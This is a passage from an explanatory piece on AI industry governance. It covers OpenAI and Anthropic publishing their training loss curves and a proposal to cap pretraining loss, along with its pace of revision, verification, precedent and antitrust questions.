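OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some secrecy, but each kept control of its own measurements. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and Anthropic published its own curve less than two weeks later. Each lab uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

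Labs would have to revise the limit very quickly. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, OpenAI's models would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with about eleven months at the earlier rate. Labs would also keep finding better training methods while the limit held, so if they relaxed it after a year, a single new model could make a year's progress at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods, but compliance would be much harder to verify than a score.

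They still favor the proposal as it stands because a flawed limit would slow development somewhat and the labs could amend it later. This is close to the argument from precedent, and it is reasonable if the first version does lead to a stricter one. UL's early lists became stricter in this way, but insurers were demanding better tests at the time.

The proposal also leaves open how far the labs would have to agree. Pachocki wants an industry standard, while Kaplan describes labs adopting common limits individually. Separate promises would probably be easier to defend against an antitrust suit than a joint agreement, but also easier to abandon.
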